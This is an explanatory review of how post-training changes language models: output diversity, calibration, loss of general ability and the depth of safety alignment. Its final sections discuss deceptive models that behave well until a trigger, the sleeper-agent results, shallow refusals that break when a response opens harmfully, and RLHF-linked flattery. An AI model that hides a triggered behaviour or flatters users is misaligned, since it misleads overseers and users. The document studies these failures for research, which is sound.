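The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse became popular through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, then at Conjecture. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a model trained to follow instructions. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens a probability above 99 per cent. If janus changed a sentence in the middle of the reply, the model usually returned to much the same ending.

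Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the answers, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. A temperature of T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and a thousand unsuitable ones share the rest equally. At a temperature of 1.4 that token still has 79 per cent, but at 1.9 it has only 30 per cent and the unsuitable tokens share the other 70. If training has made the sensible alternatives about as unlikely as the nonsense, no single temperature brings back only the sensible ones.

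janus originally called the post "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but added a correction less than two weeks after publishing it, because credible sources had said that OpenAI did not use RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations and on model responses that labellers had given the top rating. The observations still stand, but the best-known example of mode collapse attributed to RLHF is evidence that SFT on selected answers can cause it.

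The post does include examples from RLHF. In one, which janus heard from Paul Christiano, OpenAI accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. This is collapse across prompts, but it is only an anecdote about a clear case of over-optimisation.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post from March 2023, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. It did not settle on 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's next-token probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the two tuned models. The post suggests that RLHF's KL penalty should limit the loss of variety. That argument is weak because the penalty usually keeps a model close to its SFT version, and because Kirk and colleagues later found that strengthening the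 penalty didn't help.

A commenter objected that the spread of next-token probabilities is the wrong measure, because each word of a story might be hard to predict even if every story ends at a wedding. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote more uniform poems than text-davinci-002, which was less varied than davinci. The author agreed that mode collapse is hard to measure and had not meant to deny that it exists.

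### Variety after each stage of an open pipeline

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied Olmo 3's answers were at each stage of post-training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics and story writing. The table shows the average change in how much answers to the same prompt varied in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

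| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both full pipelines, and the size of the loss depended on the data. Two other models wrote the answers used to fine-tune Think, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model and regained a median of 40 per cent of the variety that model had lost. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, because Instruct had more left.

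This helps reconcile the Olmo results with those of Kirk and colleagues. Their SFT data consisted of summaries by many different Reddit users, so the SFT model probably kept much variety, which RLHF then removed. If SFT has taught a model to imitate only one or two sources, preference training can't narrow it much further. Training on LIMA's deliberately uniform style could therefore reduce variety too. Neither study tested a model tuned on only a thousand examples.

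None of these Olmo models went through RLHF in the original sense. RL-Zero keeps nearly all the base model's variety, but its answers are much worse. Its versions answered 50 to 61 per cent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. This probably reduced the base model's variety, so the table may understate how much variety post-training removed.

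The results support the commenter's objection to next-token measures. On story prompts, Think's stories used more varied wording than the base model's but were much more alike in content. Think scored 0.80 for distinct word sequences, compared with 0.23 for the base model, but only 0.20 for differences in meaning, compared with 0.54.

Preference data can narrow a model even when raters see no difference in quality. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) attributes part of DPO's effect to "typicality bias", a preference for typical text that it credits to work by Zhang and colleagues in 2025. The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how this could work. If the reward is the answer's quality q plus a bonus for familiarity, α log π₀(y), the optimum becomes

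π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( q(y) / β )

The bonus shifts the odds between two equally good answers toward the more common one. If the reference probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and α is 0.1, InstructGPT's β of 0.02 gives an exponent of 6, and the more common answer's share rises to 92 per cent. A slight preference for familiar text can therefore greatly reduce variety when the penalty is weak.

The pattern extends beyond Olmo. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), which found that aligned models of many families and sizes produce highly uniform output.

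### Random numbers, games and poems

Unpredictable answers are better for some tasks. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models on such tasks with Meta's official assistant and models from three stages of the Tülu 3 recipe. They asked each model 1,500 times for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base models were not perfectly random, but they came much closer than the post-trained models, which strongly favoured 7. The model trained with SFT alone was the least skewed of the post-trained models.

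Asking for ten numbers in one answer made the totals for each number more even, partly because post-trained models avoid repeating numbers. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, whereas a random sequence of this kind has about three on average, and only about one in 650 has none.

West and Potts then had the models play rock paper scissors and a hiding game with seven places to hide. The opponent knew each model's probabilities and always chose the best reply to the model's most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

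| | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tülu after DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Full Tülu | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Official assistant | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

In the hiding game, SFT caused the largest drop, 52 points at the smaller size and 45 at the larger. In rock paper scissors, DPO caused a larger drop than SFT. The final reinforcement learning stage made little further difference in most cases. So SFT and preference training both make a model more predictable, and which has the larger effect depends on the task.

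Losing variety matters little in practice for random numbers, because a program can generate them more reliably than any of these models. A program can't replace a model as easily for creative writing. In a small human evaluation of poems, the base models wrote the most original ones, and post-training seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original.

Changing the prompt can restore some variety. When janus made text-davinci-002 continue a session with a Python interpreter, its random numbers were even more evenly spread than davinci's. The same code worked much less well inside a chat. So training had not removed the model's ability to give varied answers, but ordinary requests no longer produced them.

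### When less variety is an improvement

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong or irrelevant. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of variety after alignment comes from removing these answers. They also find that aligned models write longer answers, each covering information that the base model spreads over several.

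Suppose three good ways to save on heating are insulation, a lower thermostat and a heat pump. A base model might suggest one of them at random each time, while the aligned model always lists all three. A measure that compares whole answers would show that the aligned model's answers vary less, but not that each one gives the reader more information.

Lake and colleagues found little evidence that alignment suppresses useful information. They then tried to reproduce the aligned models' answers by giving base models a few examples and rough hints about what to include. The base models' answers were as similar to the aligned answers as the aligned answers were to each other. This further supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, although the hints supplied some of the content, and someone using a base model alone would have to know what to hint at.

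*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that prompting and fine-tuning both suppress unhelpful content and lead to longer, more comprehensive answers. A base model with a good prompt can therefore also give less varied answers.

The Olmo experiments support this defence much more on some tasks than on others. Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct answers only. When they excluded wrong answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on tests of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, and 38 per cent and under 10 per cent on two programming benchmarks. Removing errors therefore explains nearly all the loss on one programming benchmark but very little of it on the tests of precise instructions.

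The narrowing among correct answers also makes repeated sampling less useful. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Still, a single answer from Think was right more often than the base model's most common answer.

Lake and colleagues studied open-ended question answering, and their argument doesn't extend to requests whose possible answers can't be combined. A writer can't merge six plots into one story without losing what made each of them different, and a player in a hiding game can hide in only one place at a time. For story prompts, the 16 base-model answers amounted to 6.9 distinct stories by one measure, while those from Think and Instruct amounted to about 2.6. A language model acting as judge still preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97 per cent of the time. The assistant is therefore the better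 choice for getting one good story, though it may not be for getting sixteen different ones.

### Confidence after post-training

The best-known evidence on calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make them less so even when accuracy improves. Partly because of this finding, the post disputing RLHF's role in mode collapse accepts that RLHF can narrow a model's probabilities.

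*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on questions reworded in several ways. Combining answers across the rewordings barely improved the base model's calibration, which suggests that its confidence was already sound for each wording. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. Meta used both SFT and RLHF to make the chat version, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference. *BaseCal* (2026), which plots calibration for OLMo 2 after different post-training stages, cites evidence that both instruction tuning and RLHF cause overconfidence.

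RLHF can itself make a model's confidence less accurate, through the reward model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models often favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct. PPO then trains the language model to sound confident.

Automatic checks don't avoid the problem if they reward only correctness. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), three small models trained with different rewards, and the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfidence. Rewards based on the Brier score left one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, well calibrated. The Brier score penalises a stated confidence c by (1 − c)² if the answer is right and by c² if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the average penalty is

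p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest when c = p. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it reports 60 per cent confidence and 0.40 if it reports certainty. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach honest confidence if the reward measures it.

Training a model to be an assistant naturally makes its token probabilities somewhat less calibrated. If a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, a good assistant should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four conversations out of five and "no" in the fifth. The probability of the word "probably" is then close to 100 per cent and no longer reflects the model's uncertainty about the claim. The confidence the model states in words needs to be calibrated instead, and models tend to be overconfident in what they state too.

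A developer who keeps the base model can use its better calibration to restore some of the calibration lost in post-training, without giving up the post-trained model's better answers. *BaseCal* uses signals from the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence, working from the post-trained model's internal representations. It also describes a simpler method, which adjusts the temperature until the post-trained model's probabilities match the base model's.

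## Does moving away from the base model cost general ability?

Post-training can make a model worse at things its base did well. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax when it comes from training the model to be helpful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid it because it gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models. Their InstructGPT models lost some ability this way, while the larger models that Anthropic trained in the same year mostly did not. Later experiments suggest that a model's distance from its starting point predicts the loss only roughly.

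### InstructGPT's losses and the remedy

The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored on public benchmarks when the prompt included a few solved examples. In SQuAD v2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and in RTE it judges whether a passage supports a conclusion.

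| | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Plain RLHF lowered scores by 18 points on SQuAD and 13 in translation, but raised the RTE score by almost 10. SFT alone also lowered scores by 4 or 5 points on three of the five tests, so reinforcement learning was not the only stage that reduced ability. The RLHF models started from a different SFT model, so the gap between the SFT and RLHF columns does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

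Some of the loss may come from how the benchmarks score answers. SQuAD and DROP use F1, which combines the share of the model's words that belong to the expected answer with the share of expected words that the model wrote. If the expected answer is "25 to 44", the reply "People aged 25 to 44 were second" contains all three expected words but scores 0.6 because its other four words count against it. A model that has learned to write fuller answers can therefore lose points even if its reading comprehension hasn't declined.

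The SFT model scored 12 points below GPT-3 on DROP without solved examples in the prompt, but slightly above it with them. Such examples show a model what form of answer to give, so the loss probably came from answering in the wrong format. Adding examples reduced the RLHF model's losses on SQuAD and in translation only a little, so format doesn't explain most of those losses.

Ouyang and colleagues countered these losses by mixing pre-training text into the training. This removed the losses on SQuAD and HellaSwag in the table and about three-quarters of the losses on DROP and in translation. Contractors liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without this text.

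A stronger KL penalty was simpler but worked less well. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3 as the reference for the penalty and raised its coefficient to 2, a hundred times the default. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is a fairly direct test of whether keeping a model near its base protects its abilities.

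The likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, which cover a far narrower range than pre-training text. A model can stay close to GPT-3 on those responses and still change how it handles a reading test or a French sentence.

### Why Anthropic's larger models did not lose

Bai and colleagues, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether alignment training compromises a model's capabilities, and for large models answered "an almost-categorical no". They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, school science questions and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Small models got much worse after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models when the prompt contained no solved examples, and equally well when it did. The large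 models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the programming scores of models that had already trained on code.

Bai and colleagues expect model size to be part of the explanation, since earlier work had found larger models much less prone to forgetting. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the InstructGPT model that lost 18 points on SQuAD was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model.

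The choice of tests probably matters as much. Most of Anthropic's seven benchmarks have the model choose between given answers, whereas InstructGPT's largest losses were on tests where it had to write the answer itself. On HellaSwag, which both groups used, the results differ only slightly. Plain RLHF lowered the largest InstructGPT model's score by 3 or 4 points, while Anthropic's large models gained. Bai and colleagues also had no supervised stage on human demonstrations, and they used reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for InstructGPT. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

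Anthropic's models kept their scores even though their divergence from their pre-RLHF versions could approach 100 nats on conversation prompts. Evidently, a model can diverge a lot on one kind of prompt without performing worse on another.

Bai and colleagues also warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about alignment training. The warning applies to the more recent experiments on forgetting, which mostly use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

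### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the loss of general ability in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They first fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, then ran repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a reward model. They call this RLHF, although each update is supervised. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while scores on multiple-choice common-sense questions rose at first and fell later. Much the same split between tasks separates InstructGPT's results from Anthropic's.

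They then compared ways of reducing the loss. The most successful was also one of the simplest. If θ₀ stands for the model's weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

A weight of 0.020 that RLHF raised to 0.030 becomes 0.024 at α = 0.4. Developers can try many values of α without retraining, because they need only the two finished models.

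Every method that reduced the loss of ability also reduced the reward. Averaging gave the best compromise, keeping more ability at a given reward than almost any other method. The other methods included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added parameters, and penalising changes to the outputs. In separate tests with PPO, averaging also compared well with a KL penalty.

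Lin and colleagues also tried training on pre-training text again, much as Ouyang and colleagues had. Averaging did better on two of three benchmarks, even when they used up to four times as much of this text as RLHF data. They suggest the replayed text was too small a sample, since it covered only about 0.01 per cent of the pre-training data.

Averaging and a penalty on weight changes both keep the weights closer to the starting model, but the penalty gave a worse compromise. Which changes the model keeps must therefore matter, as well as how far it moves. Lin and colleagues found that averaging only the lower layers, which process the text first, consistently improved both reward and benchmark scores. They argue that different tasks rely on similar features in these layers, so combining two models gives each task more useful features to draw on. They support this with a theory of a much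 simpler classifier. Using a different α for each part of the network improved the compromise further, and this method also worked on Mistral 7B.

All these losses are relative to the model after its supervised stage, so they exclude any ability it lost during that stage.

### Distance predicts forgetting only moderately

Shenfeld and colleagues' forgetting law, based mostly on a toy task, suggests that developers could predict lost ability from the KL divergence on the new task alone. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the idea on more models and tasks. They trained four chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering MMLU questions, or solving Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average change in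 performance on the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests.

The supervised models trained on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with an automatic check. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| | SFT, gain | SFT, loss | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss |
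|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. Before training, Llama 8B won 41.6 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. After SFT on Countdown puzzles it won none, and after GRPO on the same puzzles it won 42.0 per cent.

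Chen and colleagues traced the difference to on-policy data. Removing GRPO's KL penalty had little effect, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison between responses learned less but forgot about as little. Models trained with SFT also forgot little if they generated a new set of correct answers to train on at the start of each pass. A single set generated before training was not enough, because the model soon moved away from the version that had generated it.

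This is hard to reconcile with a textbook argument that SFT should preserve old behaviour better. SFT and penalised reinforcement learning minimise the divergence from their targets in opposite directions, and only SFT's direction heavily penalises missing part of the target distribution.

Chen and colleagues explain the contradiction with a simulation. The target distribution has two peaks, a large one for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. If the model has only one peak, training must stretch or move it to reach the new task, and reinforcement learning indeed forgets slightly more, losing 0.70 of the overlap with the old peak against 0.64 for SFT. If the model already has a second, misplaced peak, reinforcement learning moves that peak to the new task and leaves the old one mostly unchanged, while SFT shifts probability from the old peak to the new task and loses 0.12 of the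 overlap. Language models can already do many things, so they are probably more like the model with two peaks. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was further away.

They also measured the divergence from the starting model to the trained one, using 100 examples from the new task. Across the 18 results for the two smallest models, this divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with lost ability, so it accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation. It separates GRPO from SFT on each task, but it poorly predicts which SFT model lost more. In four of the six comparisons between SFT on the larger model's answers and SFT on the model's own answers, the model that moved further lost less. When Qwen 1.5B was trained on MMLU, for example, the model with a divergence of 3.0 lost 14.0 points, and the one with a divergence of 9.2 lost 11.9.

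Comparing distances across tasks is even less reliable. On Countdown, GRPO moved Llama 1B by 70.6, further than any method moved it on the other two tasks, yet the model lost no general ability. Pooling tasks with different prompts and response lengths is probably part of why the correlation is weak.

On-policy data doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its general ability either. Lin and colleagues' model also trained on its own fresh responses, and it lost ability as its reward rose. They used a learned reward model, whereas Chen and colleagues used automatic checks throughout, so the low forgetting reported in *Retaining by Doing* may not carry over to RLHF.

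### Holding a supervised model near its start

Li, Liang and colleagues (*Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, 2026) compared several ways of limiting drift during SFT. They trained Qwen3.5-4B for roughly one pass over 1,000 records of a software agent fixing bugs. This is as light as LIMA in number of examples, but each record is far longer than a chat response.

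Their KL penalty pulls the model towards its starting predictions at every token. Adding it amounts to training towards a mixture,

target = (1 − α) × starting model's prediction + α × demonstrated token

where α is 1 for plain SFT. The penalty they chose sets α to 0.91. Another method, proximal SFT, limits how much training can raise a demonstrated token's probability relative to a recent version of the model.

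Their own method, PG-SFT, chooses a separate α for each turn of the agent's work. The starting model scores the demonstrated text twice, once normally and once with a hint about the action the agent takes next. If the hint raises a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.7, it closes half of the gap to certainty, so α is 0.5 for a turn consisting of that one token. Training then pushes hardest on turns that follow from the agent's decision, and more gently on turns that remain hard to predict even when the decision is known.

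The table shows the distance per token from the starting model, measured on held-out agent records, and the number of problems each model solved.

| | Distance | Bug fixing (of 89) | Science (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | Programming (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 |
| SFT | 0.0732 | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 0.0431 | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 |
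| PG-SFT | 0.0080 | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 |
| Same α = 0.35 throughout | 0.0057 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 |
| Proximal SFT | 0.0026 | 53 | 142 | 112 | 63 |

After plain SFT, the model fixed five more bugs but solved 41 fewer problems on the other three tests, which shows that fine-tuning on a thousand examples can reduce a model's general ability. Adding the KL penalty reduced the drift by about two-fifths but preserved no more ability. Proximal SFT kept the model closest to its starting point and preserved most of its other abilities, but the model didn't learn to fix more bugs. Proximal SFT also kept a second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, closest to its starting point, but that model then fixed only 12 bugs, compared with 18 before training and 31 after plain SFT.

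Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed KL penalty doesn't reliably preserve ability. Their results support this for the weak penalty they chose. The run with α = 0.35 is equivalent to a penalty almost 19 times as strong. It solved 326 problems on the three other tests, slightly more than the starting model's 322, but it didn't learn the new task. All three models with a distance of 0.008 or less kept nearly all of their total, while both models beyond 0.04 lost about an eighth of it.

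Distance from the base model separates large losses of ability from small ones in these experiments, but we can't use it to tell which of the nearby models learned anything or which skills changed. Li and colleagues ran each method only once, so differences of ten or so problems could be due to chance. On the second model, the KL penalty kept more ability than plain SFT, but the KL run was also only about a fifth as long.

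### What a small distance guarantees

A small enough KL divergence does guarantee that a model's scores stay the same, but only on the prompts that went into the measurement. If two models differ by K nats over whole responses, the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, can differ by at most

√( K / 2 )

This result, known as Pinsker's inequality, holds whichever of the two models comes first in the divergence. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, accuracy can't change by more than 10 percentage points. To guarantee a change of no more than 1 point, the divergence has to be at most 0.0002 nats.

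Trained models are rarely that close to their starting points. Proximal SFT moved Qwen3.5-4B by just 0.0026 nats per token, but that adds up to 2.6 nats over a 1,000-token response. The limit is then above 1, so it rules out nothing. Models this close often keep their abilities in practice, but a small distance alone doesn't ensure it.

A large distance from the base model doesn't imply a loss of general ability. If a base model opens 1 per cent of its answers with a greeting and the tuned model opens 99 per cent that way, the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base is about 4.5 nats, even if their answers are otherwise the same.

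Low divergence from the base model shows that a model has kept an ability only if developers measure it on prompts that call for that ability. A model could lose its French but answer every English request exactly as before, and divergence measured on the English requests would be zero. Prompts from the new task are convenient, but they give only weak evidence about other abilities. Where a good benchmark exists, running it is more informative than measuring divergence. Divergence is more useful for the many abilities that no benchmark covers, provided that developers measure it on a wide range of text and average over the base model's responses, so that behaviour the tuned model has dropped counts.

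The largest RLHF model in these experiments is the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT from 2022, so they don't cover RLHF at the scale of current frontier models. Anthropic's results suggest that the loss of general ability shrinks as models grow, but given InstructGPT's losses, it isn't safe to assume this without testing it on tasks where the model has to write its own answers.

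## Is light supervised tuning enough for safe behaviour?

A model can be too close to its base to be safe. A base model imitates the people who wrote its training text, and some of them were abusive, dishonest or willing to explain how to hurt someone. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) put 330 harmful requests to two base models and their official chat versions, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 68.6 per cent of the time, while the chat version never did. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 85.4 and 2.1 per cent.

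A model that always answers safely must be some minimum distance from its base, which depends only on how often the base already answers safely. Llama 2's base does so 31.4 per cent of the time, so an always-safe model must be at least ln(1 / 0.314), or 1.16 nats, away from it on these requests. For Gemma the minimum is 1.92 nats. Both are small compared with the 100 nats that the RLHF runs of Bai and colleagues could approach on other prompts, so the need for safety doesn't by itself justify a very large departure from the base.

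Light SFT might change a model too little to make it safe, but RLHF can add new faults. Bai and colleagues' over-optimised models recommended therapy to mildly annoyed users, and many researchers blame RLHF for models' flattery of users.

### LIMA's 13 safety examples

Of LIMA's 1,000 training prompts, 13 were to some degree toxic or malevolent. Zhou and colleagues wrote answers that partly or fully refused these requests and explained why. When they tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts, it responded safely to 80 per cent of them, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example, but was more likely to respond unsafely when the user only implied a malicious aim.

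With so few prompts, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 61 to 92 per cent for the whole set and from 26 to 88 per cent for the malicious requests. Zhou and colleagues report no results for a version trained without the 13 examples, so the test can't show what those examples contributed. The LessWrong post *MetaAI* objects that Zhou and colleagues didn't give the other assistants the same test and chose most of the prompts themselves. It cites Schneier's law, which holds that anyone can design a security system they can't break themselves.

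LIMA's data did worse in the comparison by Chen, Perin and colleagues, where Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers more often after fine-tuning on it than before. This is probably because the data contains far more examples of helping than of refusing. Only about one in 77 of its answers is a refusal. The URIAL prompt, which has one refusal among its three sample answers, prevented most harmful answers. Light methods can therefore produce many refusals if the examples include enough of them.

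Whether 80 per cent is enough depends on what kind of safety is required. In the comments on *MetaAI*, a reader distinguishes two meanings of a "99.7 per cent aligned" model. Either 99.7 per cent of its responses are good, or there is a 99.7 per cent chance that it will always be safe, whoever uses it. Under the first meaning, a model that answers 300 requests has about a 59 per cent chance of failing at least once. Zhou and colleagues measured safety only in the first sense.

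### A writer who behaves well until a trigger

*MetaAI* also makes a theoretical case against light tuning, and calls that case "idiosyncratic". *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, from the same discussion, sets out the steps. A base model gives some probability to harmful and dishonest writers, because such people wrote part of the web. A small set of good examples fits both an honest writer and a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger appears, so fine-tuning on those examples can't remove the deceptive writer. According to the argument, RLHF can, because it stops the model from being purely a predictor of text.

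A simple Bayesian model supports the claim about examples. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.90 to a text's writer being honest, 0.09 to the writer being openly harmful and 0.01 to the writer being deceptive. A thousand good answers nearly rule out the openly harmful writer, but honest and deceptive writers are equally likely to produce them, so the odds of honest against deceptive stay at 90 to 1.

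But the odds would also stay at 90 to 1 after a million good examples. Only an example that contains the trigger and a good response to it would change them, so a small dataset matters only because it covers fewer situations. The argument also depends on the initial probability of deceptive writers, which *MetaAI* calls high without measuring it. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it may do more than choose between fixed characters. LIMA's known failures don't point to deception either, since the thirteen refusals in its training data probably didn't teach it to recognise implied malice.

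The claim about RLHF is weaker. If the trigger never comes up in training, the honest and deceptive writers give the same responses and earn the same rewards, so the odds between them again stay at 90 to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret penalised RLHF as a Bayesian update to a predictor.

RLHF has a narrower advantage in that it can penalise lapses in the model's own responses. If a model lapses once in 1,000 responses, answering each of InstructGPT's 31,144 reinforcement learning prompts once will produce about 31 lapses, and the reward model can give each a low score. Supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations can't do this because they contain no lapses. The penalties help with occasional misbehaviour on familiar prompts, but not with a trigger that training never includes.

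The post's author says only that RLHF can escape "in theory", and thought it had failed to suppress such characters in an earlier version of ChatGPT but had worked much better than expected in GPT-4. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a paper that bears directly on the question, *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained the deception into their models, so their result shows that safety training can miss a hidden behaviour, but not that ordinary base models have one.

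### Refusals in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found that the safety of fully trained chat models can depend heavily on how a response begins. The Llama and Gemma chat models they tested opened more than 96 per cent of their answers to harmful requests with a stock refusal such as "I cannot". When they made the base models begin with a refusal, the share of their answers that were harmful fell to between 1 and 16 per cent, depending on the model and the wording. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually don't go on to help.

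Safety training can take a shortcut by raising the probability of a refusal at the start of a response and changing little after it. To test whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base at every token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The later predictions therefore do little to stop a harmful answer that has begun without a refusal, and the chat models did become much more likely to continue with harmful content after such an opening.

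Neither training method naturally corrects this. People who write demonstrations rarely start a harmful answer and then change their minds, so SFT contains few examples of recovery. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so the reward model has almost nothing to penalise. RLHF can't correct what the model doesn't do during training, which is the same gap as in the deceptive-writer argument.

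Qi and colleagues tested a supervised remedy. They added training examples in which a response starts badly and then returns to a refusal. This made the model's safety extend further into its responses, and often made it more robust. So carefully designed examples can repair a weakness that remains after a full pipeline.

Their finding has held up, at least as a description of what models write. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety alignment as shallow. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text partway through a response. Its researchers inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the internal state at that point. It separated the two kinds of text clearly, and more clearly when the marker came later in the response. A model may therefore carry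 an internal signal that its text is harmful and still continue writing it.

### Safety under later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant again for a particular task, and its safety training may not survive. Ji and colleagues call this tendency to return to pre-trained behaviour elasticity. They start from the fact that a model which predicts text well can also compress it well, and derive a law for how a small amount of further training changes the model's fit to its earlier datasets. The change is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

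size₁ × change₁ = size₂ × change₂

For Olmo 3, the fit to the post-training data would change about 130 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. For a post-training set the size of LIMA's, the ratio would be about 8 million. But the derivation assumes the model learns all the datasets together, whereas in practice it learns them one after another, so these ratios are only a rough guide to how fragile light SFT is.

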